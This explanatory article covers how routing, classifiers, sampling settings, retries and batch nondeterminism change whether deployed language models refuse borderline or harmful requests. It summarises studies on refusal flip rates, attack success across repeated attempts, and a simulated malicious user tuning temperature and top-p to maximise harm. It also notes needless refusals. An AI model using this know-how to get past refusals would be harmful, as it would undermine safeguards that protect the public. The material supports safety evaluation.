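# How sampling, routing and retries change the safety behaviour of deployed language models

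## The parts of a deployed language-model service

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, calculating each piece from the text before it. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers used in these calculations. Developers also train the model to decline certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. Most people use a model through a service rather than running the weights themselves. The service may be a chat product, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, or another application that sends users' requests to a model through an application programming interface (API).

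A deployed language-model service has several parts besides the model's weights. A router may choose among several models, classifiers may block the request or the answer, sampling settings control how random the wording is, and a retry rule determines what happens after a failed attempt. Any of these can change whether the service answers a borderline request, meaning one that the same model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers.

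Safety tests often cover only part of a deployed service. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the safety document released with GPT-5 in August 2025, describes a system of several models behind a router. OpenAI lists six models in the family, but the card focuses on two and puts the evaluations of the others in an appendix. Anyone assessing such a service therefore has to determine whether a safety result from testing one model holds for the service people use.

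### The path of one request

Four parties can influence the answer. The developer trains the model and usually supplies the classifiers. A cloud host, such as Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, may offer the developer's model on its own platform. The application builder writes the product and chooses the settings that the API allows it to change. The user types the request. The table follows the order in which a service usually handles a request, though this order can differ between services.

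| Part | Who sets it | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway or application framework | The builder picks it; its maker decides how it passes settings on | Usually nothing |
| Router | The developer, or a builder with rules of its own | Sometimes the name of a model |
| Input classifier | The developer; a host or builder may add another | A block notice, if the application displays one |
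| Model and effort level | The developer trains it; the builder picks the name and the level | The product's label, which may not match the model that answered |
| Sampler | The developer sets defaults; the builder may change them where the API allows | Nothing |
| Output classifier | The developer; a host or builder may add another | A pause, or an answer that breaks off |
| Retry rule | The builder, or the developer by default | Sometimes a notice that another model answered |

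A gateway is an intermediary that gives builders one interface to many developers' models, and it can alter requests on the way. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, its gateway silently ignores three sampling settings for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, so the request succeeds without them. Application frameworks, the libraries builders use to assemble their products, can drop settings by accident. According to Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026), the company's framework used to drop an explicit temperature of 0, the least random setting, for Claude models because its code treated zero as "not set". Anthropic's API then applied its default, near 1.0, which was close to the most random setting it allowed.

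Next, the router picks the served model, which produces the answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 router, as launched, chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller "mini" versions took over. The same prompt from the same user could therefore go to different models at different times of day. OpenAI also trained the router continuously on signals from real use, so its choices could change even when the models stayed the same.

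A model name can also act as a simple router. In OpenAI's *Model guidance*, "gpt-5.6" is an alias for the model gpt-5.6-sol. A developer can later point an alias at a different model without any change to the builder's code.

A safety classifier is a separate model that reads a request or an answer and can block it. Anthropic runs such checks on every user request to its Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 models. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories of block: cyber harm, biological harm, help with developing competing AI models, attempts to make the model reproduce its internal reasoning, and a general group for other policy areas. The category for competing models enforces Anthropic's commercial terms, and Anthropic warns that benign work can trigger this category and the cyber, biological and general ones. The number of classifier blocks is therefore a poor measure of how many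 requests are dangerous.

The model then receives the request, along with the builder's standing instructions (the system prompt) and an effort level, which controls how much work the model puts into a response. Many builders never change the defaults. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists the default effort as medium, down from high in the previous model, Opus 5. Opus 5.5 also has a biology classifier in addition to the cybersecurity one. A builder who relies on the defaults and changes only the model name therefore changes the weights, the effort level and the set of classifiers together.

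Further classifiers may check the output while the model generates it. OpenAI runs classifiers for cyber and biology misuse during generation on its GPT-5.6 models, and the output sometimes pauses for several seconds while they review it. With Anthropic's models, a block can come before any output or partway through, and Anthropic tells developers to discard any partial output. If an application streams its answers, i.e. displays the words as they arrive, the user may already have read that text.

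The last part is the rule for handling a failed attempt. A retry is any further attempt at the same request, on the same model or another. A fallback sends the request to a second model after the first declined or failed. Anthropic can do this on its own servers within a single API call, but availability depends on the platform hosting the model. *Fallbacks*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's manual for its testing tool Inspect, lists the Amazon, Google and Microsoft platforms as ones where the tool's fallback setting has no effect, although Anthropic now supports server-side fallback on one of its Google Cloud offerings.

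Builders can see much more of this than users, who see only what the builder decides to display. The API response described in Anthropic's *Create a Message* has fields for the served model, the reason generation stopped, and the details of any classifier block. Inspect also records the served model for every answer.

### How the sampler picks a token

Language models write in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. A token averages about 3.5 English characters for Claude, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, and a higher logit makes a token more likely. The softmax function then turns the logits into a probability distribution, in which each token gets a number between 0 and 1 and the numbers sum to 1 (Noble, *What is LLM temperature?*). The sampler draws one token according to those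 probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the process with the longer text.

Temperature, written T, enters before the softmax. With z_i as the logit of token i, the probability of that token is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature stretches the gaps between logits and concentrates probability on the favourites; a high one shrinks the gaps and gives unlikely tokens more of a chance.

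Suppose a model has to continue the sentence "The sky this morning was", and suppose its vocabulary holds just four words.

| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 1, top-k with k = 2 | T = 1, top-p with p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 2 | 0.865 | 0.644 | 0.455 | 0.731 | 0.665 |
| blue | 1 | 0.117 | 0.237 | 0.276 | 0.269 | 0.245 |
| clear | 0 | 0.016 | 0.087 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.090 |
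| pink | −1 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.102 | 0 | 0 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so here it writes "grey" every time. Pozo Ramos, in *temperature*, describes greedy decoding as the limit that sampling approaches as the temperature falls. The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would divide by zero, and in practice "temperature 0" usually means greedy decoding.

Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, then divides each of their probabilities by the sum of those probabilities so that they again add up to 1 (Noarov, Mallick and colleagues, 2026, *Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models*). With k = 2, the remaining tokens are "grey" and "blue". Their probabilities sum to 0.881, so the probability of "grey" rises from 0.644 to 0.644 / 0.881 = 0.731.

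Top-p, or nucleus, sampling limits the pool by total probability rather than by number of tokens. The newsletter *Temperature, Top-P, and Why Neither Knob Is the One You Want* defines the pool as the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds p. At p = 0.9, "grey" and "blue" together fall short, so "clear" is added, which brings the total to 0.968, and "pink" is left out. If the software applies temperature first, the size of the pool also depends on the temperature. With p still at 0.9, the pool would contain two words at T = 0.5 and all four at T = 2.

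Both cut-offs make some continuations impossible, whereas a low temperature only makes them rare. For a borderline request, the competing tokens may be the first word of a refusal and the first word of an answer, so these settings affect which one the user gets. Each drawn token becomes part of the text from which the model continues, so one early draw can determine the rest of the response.

Anthropic has recently reduced builders' control over these settings. In May 2026 it still documented a temperature setting from 0 to 1, defaulting to 1.0. Its current parameter list has an effort level but no temperature, top-p or top-k, and Pozo Ramos reports that the API rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6. A builder who calls one of these models directly through Anthropic's API may therefore get an error for a setting that OpenRouter would accept and ignore.

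OpenAI's models show a similar pattern, though the evidence here comes from its user forum. According to an error message posted in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, one GPT-5 model supports only a temperature of 1. A contributor to *Request for Compatibility Matrix* found that reasoning models generally don't accept sampling settings, although GPT-5.2 does when its effort level is "none". Testers cannot request greedy decoding on models with these restrictions.

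If a builder doesn't choose a value for a setting, the developer's default applies, and the developer can change that default. According to its *Release Notes*, Anthropic changed the default top-p for all models from 0.999 to 0.99 in 2025, aiming for better answers and fewer tool errors. The new default can exclude tokens that hold up to 1% of the probability at each step, compared with 0.1% before.

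The same prompt can get different answers even when the settings are fixed. Anthropic cautioned in its May 2026 reference that results at temperature 0.0 would not be fully deterministic. Google lets builders set a seed, a number that fixes the starting point of the random draws, but according to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, Google only makes a best effort to repeat the response. Answers can vary partly because they depend on which other requests the server processes at the same time, which is called a lack of batch invariance.

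### Refusals, judges and rates

A refusal is an answer in which the service declines the request. Compliance means supplying what was requested. A partial answer supplies some of it and withholds the rest, for instance by giving a general explanation without the working steps.

Refusals are hard to count because they take different technical forms. Anthropic distinguishes between classifier blocks, which carry the stop reason "refusal"; requests that fail validation and return an error code; and refusals that the model writes as ordinary text. A script that searches for phrases like "I can't help with that" will miss classifier blocks, whose text may be empty, while one that checks only the stop reason will miss every refusal the model writes. Monitoring error codes catches neither, because both return a success code. Assessors should state whether they count validation errors as refusals.

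The label comes from a judge, the model or person that sorts answers into refusal, partial answer and compliance, or into harmful and harmless. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card*, the judges are language models, and the main measure is "not_unsafe", which means that the answer contains nothing OpenAI's policy disallows. Flat refusals and helpful, harmless answers both pass, so a refusal rate can't be calculated from this measure.

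The refusal rate is the share of answers in which the service declines, and it means little unless the set of requests is known. A rate of 90% would be reassuring for malware requests but a serious defect for questions about household cleaning. The harmful-output rate is the share of answers to a stated set of requests that a stated judge labels harmful. The two rates do not have to add up to 100%, because a service can answer a risky-sounding question harmlessly. Whether a partial answer counts as containing the dangerous portion depends on the judge's criteria.

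### Average, stability and repeated attempts

A harmful-output rate is an average over requests and runs, so services that behave very differently can have the same rate. For example, two hypothetical services, A and B, might each receive the same 100 requests ten times. Service A gives harmful answers to the same five requests on every run and never to the other 95. Service B gives exactly one harmful answer in ten to each of 50 requests and none to the other 50. Both give 50 harmful answers out of 1,000, a rate of 5%.

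A and B differ in how stable each request's outcome is. The flip rate is the share of requests whose safety label changes at least once across repeated runs. It is 0% for A and 50% for B. A tester who ran every request once would learn exactly which requests are a problem for A, but would typically find only about five of the 50 problem requests for B, and a different handful the next day.

The two services also differ in their harmful-output rate at k attempts, which is the share of requests for which at least one of k answers is harmful. Many papers call this the attack success rate at k. At ten attempts it is 5% for A and 50% for B. A person who asks once and accepts the reply faces the same average risk with either service, but a person who regenerates the answer nine times will get at least one harmful answer to ten times as many requests from B as from A.

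## Measuring how temperature and sampling settings change refusals

Suppose a model's response can begin with only two tokens, one that opens a refusal and one that opens an answer. If the refusing token leads by d logits, the softmax formula reduces to

P(comply) = 1 / (1 + exp(d / T))

and the outcome depends only on the lead and the temperature. The table gives the probability of compliance for two requests. On the first, the refusing token leads by 3 logits. On the second, the complying token leads by half a logit, so d = −0.5.

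| Setting | Refusing token 3 logits ahead | Complying token 0.5 logits ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 100% |
| T = 0.5 | 0.25% | 73% |
| T = 1 | 4.7% | 62% |
| T = 2 | 18% | 56% |
| T = 1, top-p with p = 0.95 | 0% | 62% |

For the first request, lowering the temperature reduces harmful answers. A top-p of 0.95 eliminates them at T = 1, because the refusing token has a probability of 95.3% and is the only token kept. At T = 2 its probability is only 82%, so if the software applies temperature before top-p, the complying token can be sampled again.

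For the second request, lowering the temperature makes the model refuse less often. It complies every time under greedy decoding but refuses in 44% of runs at T = 2. A lower temperature makes the model more consistent, but this makes it safer only if the most likely token begins a refusal.

### What the two-token example leaves out

A real model can start a refusal with any of several tokens, which split the probability of refusing. If three refusing tokens have 20% each and one complying token has 40%, sampling at T = 1 starts a refusal 60% of the time. Greedy decoding always picks the complying token, because it is the most probable one.

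The first token may also not determine whether a model refuses. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) studied the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B. Of its 91 refusals of harmful requests from the JailbreakBench test set under greedy decoding, 87 began "I'm sorry, but I". A response that begins with "I" could still either refuse or comply. When they sampled at temperature 2 on requests that the model refuses under greedy decoding, 43% of responses diverged from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of those no longer matched any known refusal opening, and the rest used other refusal wording.

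Much of the decision to refuse nevertheless comes before the first token, so temperature acts on a tendency that the model has already formed. The same researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state at the end of the request. On all seven models they tested, the classifier predicted almost perfectly whether the greedy response would be a refusal.

Reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before the answer, fit the example less well. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked a refusal score, estimated from the model's internal state, through this reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the score stayed level for most of the reasoning and then dropped sharply at the end. Models with better safety training showed little or no drop. The sampler draws every token of the reasoning before the first token of the visible answer, and any of those draws may affect whether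 the model refuses.

Finally, the example has no category for nonsensical answers. With Llama 3.1 8B's default top-p of 0.9, Howard and colleagues' detector flagged 70.5% of answers as degenerate text at T = 1.5 and 99.97% at T = 2. Such answers neither refuse the request nor help the person asking, but a judge that treats every non-refusal as a failure will count them as harmful.

### Repeated runs on four small models

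In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The requests came from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, and were direct, without any trick to get round the model's training. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, giving 70,080 answers in total. Top-p and top-k were off. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance.

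For 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model, the label changed at least once across all 20 answers. Those answers span four temperatures, but a service normally runs at one, so the next table gives the flip rate across the five seeds at a fixed temperature.

| Temperature | Average | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
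| 0.3 | 13.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 16.8% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| 1 | 19.4% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

The average rises about as much between 0 and 0.3 as between 0.3 and 1. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 therefore leaves roughly 70% of the flips, and nearly all of them for Qwen 3.

The compliance rate was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, even though flips were more common there. Larsen suggests that answers at this temperature may be less coherent and so fail to engage with the request. Another possible reason, based on the two-token example, is that extra randomness produces refusals where the complying token was more likely. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

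The instability was concentrated in requests for copyrighted text. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared a label. By that standard, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of the hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen assigned these categories by keyword, and the figures are more reliable for ranking the categories than for counting unstable requests. By these figures, the copyright, hacking and misinformation groups alone would contain about 132 unstable requests, but the highest total Larsen reports for any one model is about 125. Even so, an assessor mainly concerned with malware or weapons should calculate the flip rate for those requests separately, because a test set with many copyright requests could give a high overall rate that has little to do with malware or weapons.

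For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also checked how often a single answer had the same label as the majority of five. The labels matched 98.7% of the time with greedy decoding, 95.1% at temperature 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1. These figures are somewhat too high as a measure of reliability, since the single answer is one of the five. They also measure agreement with the most common outcome, and a safety assessor may care more about the less common one. If the model refuses three times and complies twice, the majority label is refusal, so a tester who saw one refusal counts as correct.

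Larsen reports that a person needs a median of two queries to get a compliant answer, counting only the 454 combinations of request and model that produced at least one. In the other 87% of the 3,504 combinations, the model never fully complied in 20 attempts, so the median doesn't show how many queries someone would need for a request chosen at random from the set.

### How much of the variation comes from the judge

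A label can change because the model's answer changed or because the judge treated similar answers differently. To check the labels, Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the answers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of 35,005 answers. Because most of the answers were refusals, two judges who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would agree about 71% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.62, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

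The two judges agreed poorly on compliance, the label that matters most. Claude labelled 2,915 answers as compliant. The Llama judge agreed on 1,417 of them and labelled 940 as refusals. For the same set of answers, one judge gives a compliance rate of 8.3% and the other 5.6%. A tester who changed judges between two rounds could easily mistake that difference for a change in the model.

When Larsen kept only the answers on which the judges agreed, the flip rate for the two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Judge error may not account for the whole drop, because answers that divide the judges tend to be borderline, and a model whose behaviour really varies will produce more of them.

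When a model gives identical answers to a request, any difference in their labels must come from the judge. With greedy decoding (temperature 0), Llama 3.1 8B gave byte-identical answers on all five runs for 73.4% of requests. Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%, probably because of small differences in the hardware's arithmetic. Among the requests with five identical answers, the judge gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 from Llama and 9 of 154 from Qwen, so at least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips came from the judge. If the same rate applied to all of Qwen's requests, the judge would account for about 50 flips, though the other requests may well differ. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably added to the noise.

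The flip rate also depends on the number of labels. With three labels, it averaged 24.9% over all 20 settings. It falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance, and to 11.4% if they count as refusals, so that only changes between full compliance and anything less are flips.

### Newer models and higher temperatures

Larsen tested small models at temperatures up to 1. Howard and colleagues tested seven open-weight models of up to 27 billion parameters, several of them newer, at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2 with ten seeds each. They turned off reasoning mode in the models that had it. For the requests each model refused under greedy decoding, they measured how often a sampled answer was still a refusal. At temperature 2, the average was 91.9%. Qwen3.8-27B, the largest model in the study, had the lowest rate, 84.0%, so the loss of refusals isn't confined to the smallest models.

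The effect is larger when counted by request. At T = 1, between 3.2% and 17.2% of the requests each model refused under greedy decoding got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten answers. At T = 2, the share rose for every model, to between 14.5% and 38.2%.

These figures cover only refusals lost through sampling, because every request in the comparison was one that the model refused under greedy decoding. They leave out requests that the model answers greedily but sometimes refuses when sampled. About half of the 2,650 requests were ones that a model ought to answer, so some of the lost refusals were needless.

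On WildJailbreak, the study's largest test set, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's greedy refusals that remained refusals under sampling fell from 98.5% at T = 1 to 92.1% at T = 2. Over the same range, the share of requests it handled as the test set expects, refusing the harmful ones and answering the rest, fell only from 83.8% to 82.4%.

Larsen also tested Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1 and found flips on 23.6% of requests in five runs. Howard and colleagues found a non-refusal in ten runs for only 3.2% of refused requests. They used two labels where Larsen used three, included only requests the model had refused under greedy decoding, chose different requests, and applied a cut-off that removes unlikely tokens. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap. A flip rate is of little use without such details, even when the model and temperature are known.

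Howard and colleagues also propose a decoder for developers who want varied text and stable refusals. It first generates a few tokens greedily. If these look like the start of a refusal, it continues greedily and returns the refusal. Otherwise it discards them and samples as usual. At T = 2, this raised the share of refusals kept from 91.9% to 98.3% and added 2.2% to 4.3% to the median response time for other requests. It does not protect against harmful requests that the model already answers with greedy decoding.

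### Measuring average harm instead of stability

Flip rates don't show whether a setting makes a model more harmful overall. Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Code Red!*, a study of harmful programming requests, such as requests for malware. They simulated a malicious user who adjusts the settings to get as many harmful answers as possible. For each of ten models, an optimisation program tried ten combinations of temperature, top-p, top-k and repetition penalty.

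The program found at most small improvements, and none for one model. Harm fluctuated around its level in the first trial, although temperature affected it more than the other three settings did. With only ten trials to search four settings, the program could have missed a bad combination, so the experiment is better evidence that ordinary changes of setting don't change average harm much. The experiment also applied each combination to a whole set of requests, so opposite effects on different requests could cancel out.

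Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, got a different result. They trained two reasoning models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests before starting to reason, then varied the sampling settings. Harm generally rose with temperature, top-p and top-k. Temperature had the largest effect, and harm jumped markedly above 0.8 on prompts from WildJailbreak that disguise a harmful request to get it past the model's safety training.

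Part of that rise may come from how Chen and colleagues measured it. They counted an attack as successful if the model failed to refuse, so a confused or harmless answer could count. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in this experiment. When they compared four judge models, nearly a quarter of the answers that GPT-4o-mini labelled as successful attacks were not successful according to the reference labels, which came mainly from the judges' majority vote. They also plot the temperature results without giving the numbers, so the size of the rise is hard to assess.

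An older result, which Howard and colleagues cite, supports this. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that choosing the worst setting for each request greatly raised the harmful-output rate of open-weight models of that time. Finding the worst setting takes many attempts, so the increase reflects both the settings and the repeated attempts.

### Why the results can differ

The two-token formula can produce all of these patterns. The next table applies it to four hypothetical sets of 100 requests and gives the expected number of harmful answers if the service answers each request once.

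| Set of 100 requests | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal leads by 3 logits on all 100 | 0 | 0.2 | 4.7 | 18.2 |
| Refusal leads by 3 on 90, compliance by 0.5 on 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 10.5 | 22.0 |
| Refusal leads by 1 on 50, compliance by 1 on 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Compliance leads by 1 on all 100 | 100 | 88.1 | 73.1 | 62.2 |

In the first set, harm can only rise with temperature. The models that Chen and colleagues trained are probably closest to this case, since they already refused most harmful requests. The sharp rise may also have occurred because these models learned to refuse before reasoning, so a sampled response that doesn't begin with a refusal goes on to reason about the request. Before the extra training, the two models failed to refuse about 60% of the WildJailbreak requests when they reasoned.

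In the third set, some requests become more dangerous and others less, and these changes cancel out exactly. Something similar may have happened in the coding study, where many models gave harmful answers to a large share of the requests from the start. A search for a worse setting would then find little, however much the results for individual requests changed.

In the second set, as with services A and B, the average does not show the instability. Greedy decoding gives 10 harmful answers and sampling at T = 1 gives 10.5. But a tester who ran each request five times would expect about 28 of the 100 requests to change label at T = 1, and none under greedy decoding. Larsen's results are broadly similar, in that flips became more common but compliance did not rise.

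The result also depends on the range of temperatures tested. In the second set, the harmful-output rate falls slightly between greedy decoding and T = 0.5, and more than doubles between T = 1 and T = 2. Larsen tested temperatures only up to 1, while Howard and colleagues tested from 1 upward. Any claim that temperature does or doesn't affect safety should therefore specify the temperature range, the other sampling settings and the set of requests. Assessors should also report the harmful-output rate and the flip rate together.

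### Which current models still accept a temperature

Anyone repeating these experiments on a frontier model may find that the sampling settings are no longer available. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, accepted either temperature or top-p but not both, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same restriction, according to Anthropic's migration guide. Claude Opus 4.7 does not support temperature, top-p or top-k, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*.

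Routes differ in how they handle a request that still sets a temperature. OpenRouter ignores the setting. Anthropic's own API returns an error for any value other than the default, according to a developer who cites Anthropic's April 2026 guide in the forum thread *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*. Some products broke because they kept sending a temperature. The coding tool Cursor, for example, still sent one to Opus 4.7 on Amazon Bedrock after the model had stopped accepting it, as Cursor confirmed in *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*.

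The evidence for OpenAI still comes from the user reports described earlier, which suggest that its reasoning models have similar limits. People who run open-weight models themselves can still choose any sampling settings.

A gateway that ignores a setting is a bigger problem for a tester than one that returns an error. Someone who compares "temperature 0" with "temperature 1" through such a gateway gets two samples from the same setting and may conclude that temperature has no effect on safety. Testers can quickly check for this by sending a harmless creative prompt several times at each setting. If the answers vary just as much at 0 as at 1, the setting is probably not reaching the model.

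There is little published evidence from 2026 on how sampling settings change refusals in frontier models, and restrictions on changing those settings make it harder to collect. The detailed measurements come from open-weight models with at most 27 billion parameters. Applying their flip rates to a much larger commercial model would be a guess, because that model may have had more safety training and usually has classifiers around it. If a model runs only at its default temperature, the assessor should test it at that setting with repeated runs, since the builder cannot lower the temperature to reduce the variation.

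### Reasoning effort

Reasoning effort is now the setting that developers of many products can change, and the evidence on how it affects refusals is mixed. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) found that more reasoning effort improved refusals when a harmful aim became clear only from information spread across a long text, though models still gave some unsafe answers.

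Chen and colleagues found the reverse in smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. The 7-billion-parameter version failed to refuse 70.9% of harmful requests in the StrongReject test set with reasoning on, and 3.1% with it off. On WildJailbreak, turning reasoning off lowered the rate from 79.6% to 24.8%. Limiting the length of the reasoning also reduced harm on StrongReject, but made little difference on WildJailbreak until the limit was very short. But turning reasoning off also lowered the model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 50.0% to 19.3%.

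The two results may differ because developers trained the models differently. Extra reasoning can help a model recognise a harmful purpose, but the model must then act on that recognition. The sharp drop in refusal score that *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* describes suggests that weakly aligned models often fail to do so. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports that most frontier models rarely engage in harmful reasoning. When the reasoning does become harmful, the model seldom recovers, and its final answer tends to become more harmful too. Builders therefore can't assume that a higher effort level adds a safety check.

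According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, a builder can turn off thinking, Anthropic's name for this reasoning, in Claude Opus 5 only at an effort level of "high" or below. At the two higher levels, "xhigh" and "max", the API returns an error if thinking is disabled. Effort and thinking are separate settings, so testers need to record both with each result. If a product lets its users choose the effort level, a refusal rate measured at the default may not hold at the others.

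## Checking for variation that remains when the settings are fixed

An assessor can fix the temperature, the effort level and every other setting and still get different answers to the same request. Larsen saw this even under greedy decoding. Rounding in the server's arithmetic can cause this variation. Answers can also differ because servers behind the same model name run the model differently. Repeating a request can reveal the effect of rounding, but it may not reveal an altered copy of the model, because a server running that copy may give the same altered answer every time.

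### Why temperature 0 can give different text

Computers store most of the numbers in a language model with a limited number of digits and round the result of each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 and 4, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230, then loses the second 4 in the same way, so the total is 1,230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives a list of eight numbers with 102 possible totals, depending on the order of addition.

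On a server, the order in which numbers are added depends on how many requests arrive at once. The server processes requests together in a batch, and programs called kernels divide each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, among many cores that calculate in parallel. When the batch is large, a kernel can give each core whole sums to calculate. When the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum across several cores and combine the partial results at the end. Because rounding depends on the order of addition, the same request can produce slightly different logits at busy and quiet times.

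These differences usually have no effect, because the most probable token leads by a much larger margin, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model continuing "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and", with a probability of 0.500 for "eggs" and 0.499 for "butter". If rounding reverses their order, greedy decoding picks "butter", and the rest of the text may change too. On a borderline request, such a reversal can turn a refusal into an answer.

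In ordinary text generation, a server that received exactly the same batch of requests again would repeat its answers, but users can't control which other requests are in the batch. Many accounts instead attribute the variation to cores that finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this is wrong for ordinary text generation, because the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same chip, gives exactly the same result each time. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, have a further source of variation. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiFR* that the other requests can affect which part a token goes through.

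### Batch-invariant kernels and their cost

A kernel is batch-invariant if it adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab tested such kernels on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, by requesting 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0. With standard kernels, the model produced 80 different answers, all with the same first 102 tokens. Then 992 of the 1,000 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 were identical.

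This experiment measured variation in text rather than in refusals, and text may well vary more. A refusal usually starts within the first few tokens, long before these answers diverged. Refusals may vary more in reasoning models, which write far more before the answer.

Batch-invariant kernels make the server slower. In a test with the smaller Qwen3-8B on one chip, the standard version of vLLM, a widely used serving program, took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 60% longer than the standard version. Thinking Machines Lab had made little effort to optimise these kernels, so later versions may be faster. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds on this work and describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, another serving program.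 Only the server's operator can turn on such a mode.

Joshi and colleagues object to making determinism the goal. They argue that a single fixed answer per request hides rare harmful outputs, and that a deterministic service lets an attacker reliably repeat a successful exploit. Their first point matters for any product that samples at a temperature above 0, because a test at temperature 0 would not show how much its answers vary. Batch-invariant kernels still help to find out why an answer changed, since they remove one possible cause.

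### What a seed can fix

The random draws in sampling are a separate source of variation, and a seed can reproduce them. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists where variation can enter an AI agent (a system that uses a model to take actions) and what would control each source. The table adapts that list.

| Source of variation | Does a seed control it? | What else an assessor can do |
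|---|---|---|
| Random token draws | Yes, if the model, input, settings and arithmetic stay the same | Repeat the request and report the spread |
| Batches, kernels, numerical precision, model version | Usually not in a managed service | Run the model on a server with fixed software and batching |
| Retrieved documents and stored memory in the prompt | No | Save the full input and reuse it |
| Time-outs, retries and fallbacks | No | Fix the application's rules and log each attempt |
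| Live websites and databases | No | Replay recorded responses |

Rounding also changes the probabilities the sampler draws from. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured this in four open-weight models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, on three types of NVIDIA chip and one from Huawei. They ran questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, 50 times in batches of 2 to 16 requests. At each step they compared the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens across the runs. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%.

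The 90% figure understates the effect where more than one token is likely, because most of the probabilities were close to zero. Variation was largest for tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8, which follows from the softmax function. In the two-token example at T = 1, a small change ε in the lead changes a token's probability p by about p(1 − p)ε. That is 0.25ε at p = 0.5 but only 0.01ε at p = 0.99, so rounding affects borderline requests most.

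This is a minor problem for a product that samples at temperature 1. A request with a 50% chance of refusal already gets different outcomes from one run to the next, and a shift to 52% would hardly be noticeable. Fu and colleagues suggest estimating the effect of rounding from the token probabilities in a single run. They did not measure refusals, but this method could help safety testers. If an API returns these probabilities, the requests worth repeating are those with a near-tie between tokens at the start of the answer.

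### How often batching changes a refusal

In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) measured the effect on safety directly in four linked studies at temperature 0. The safety prompts included harmful requests, attempts to get round a model's training, and questions that test for bias, so the figures are not pure refusal rates.

| Study | What it covered | Result |
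|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 3 models of 1 to 3 billion parameters; 31,410 scored records | 0.51% of safety labels changed, against 0.14% on ordinary questions |
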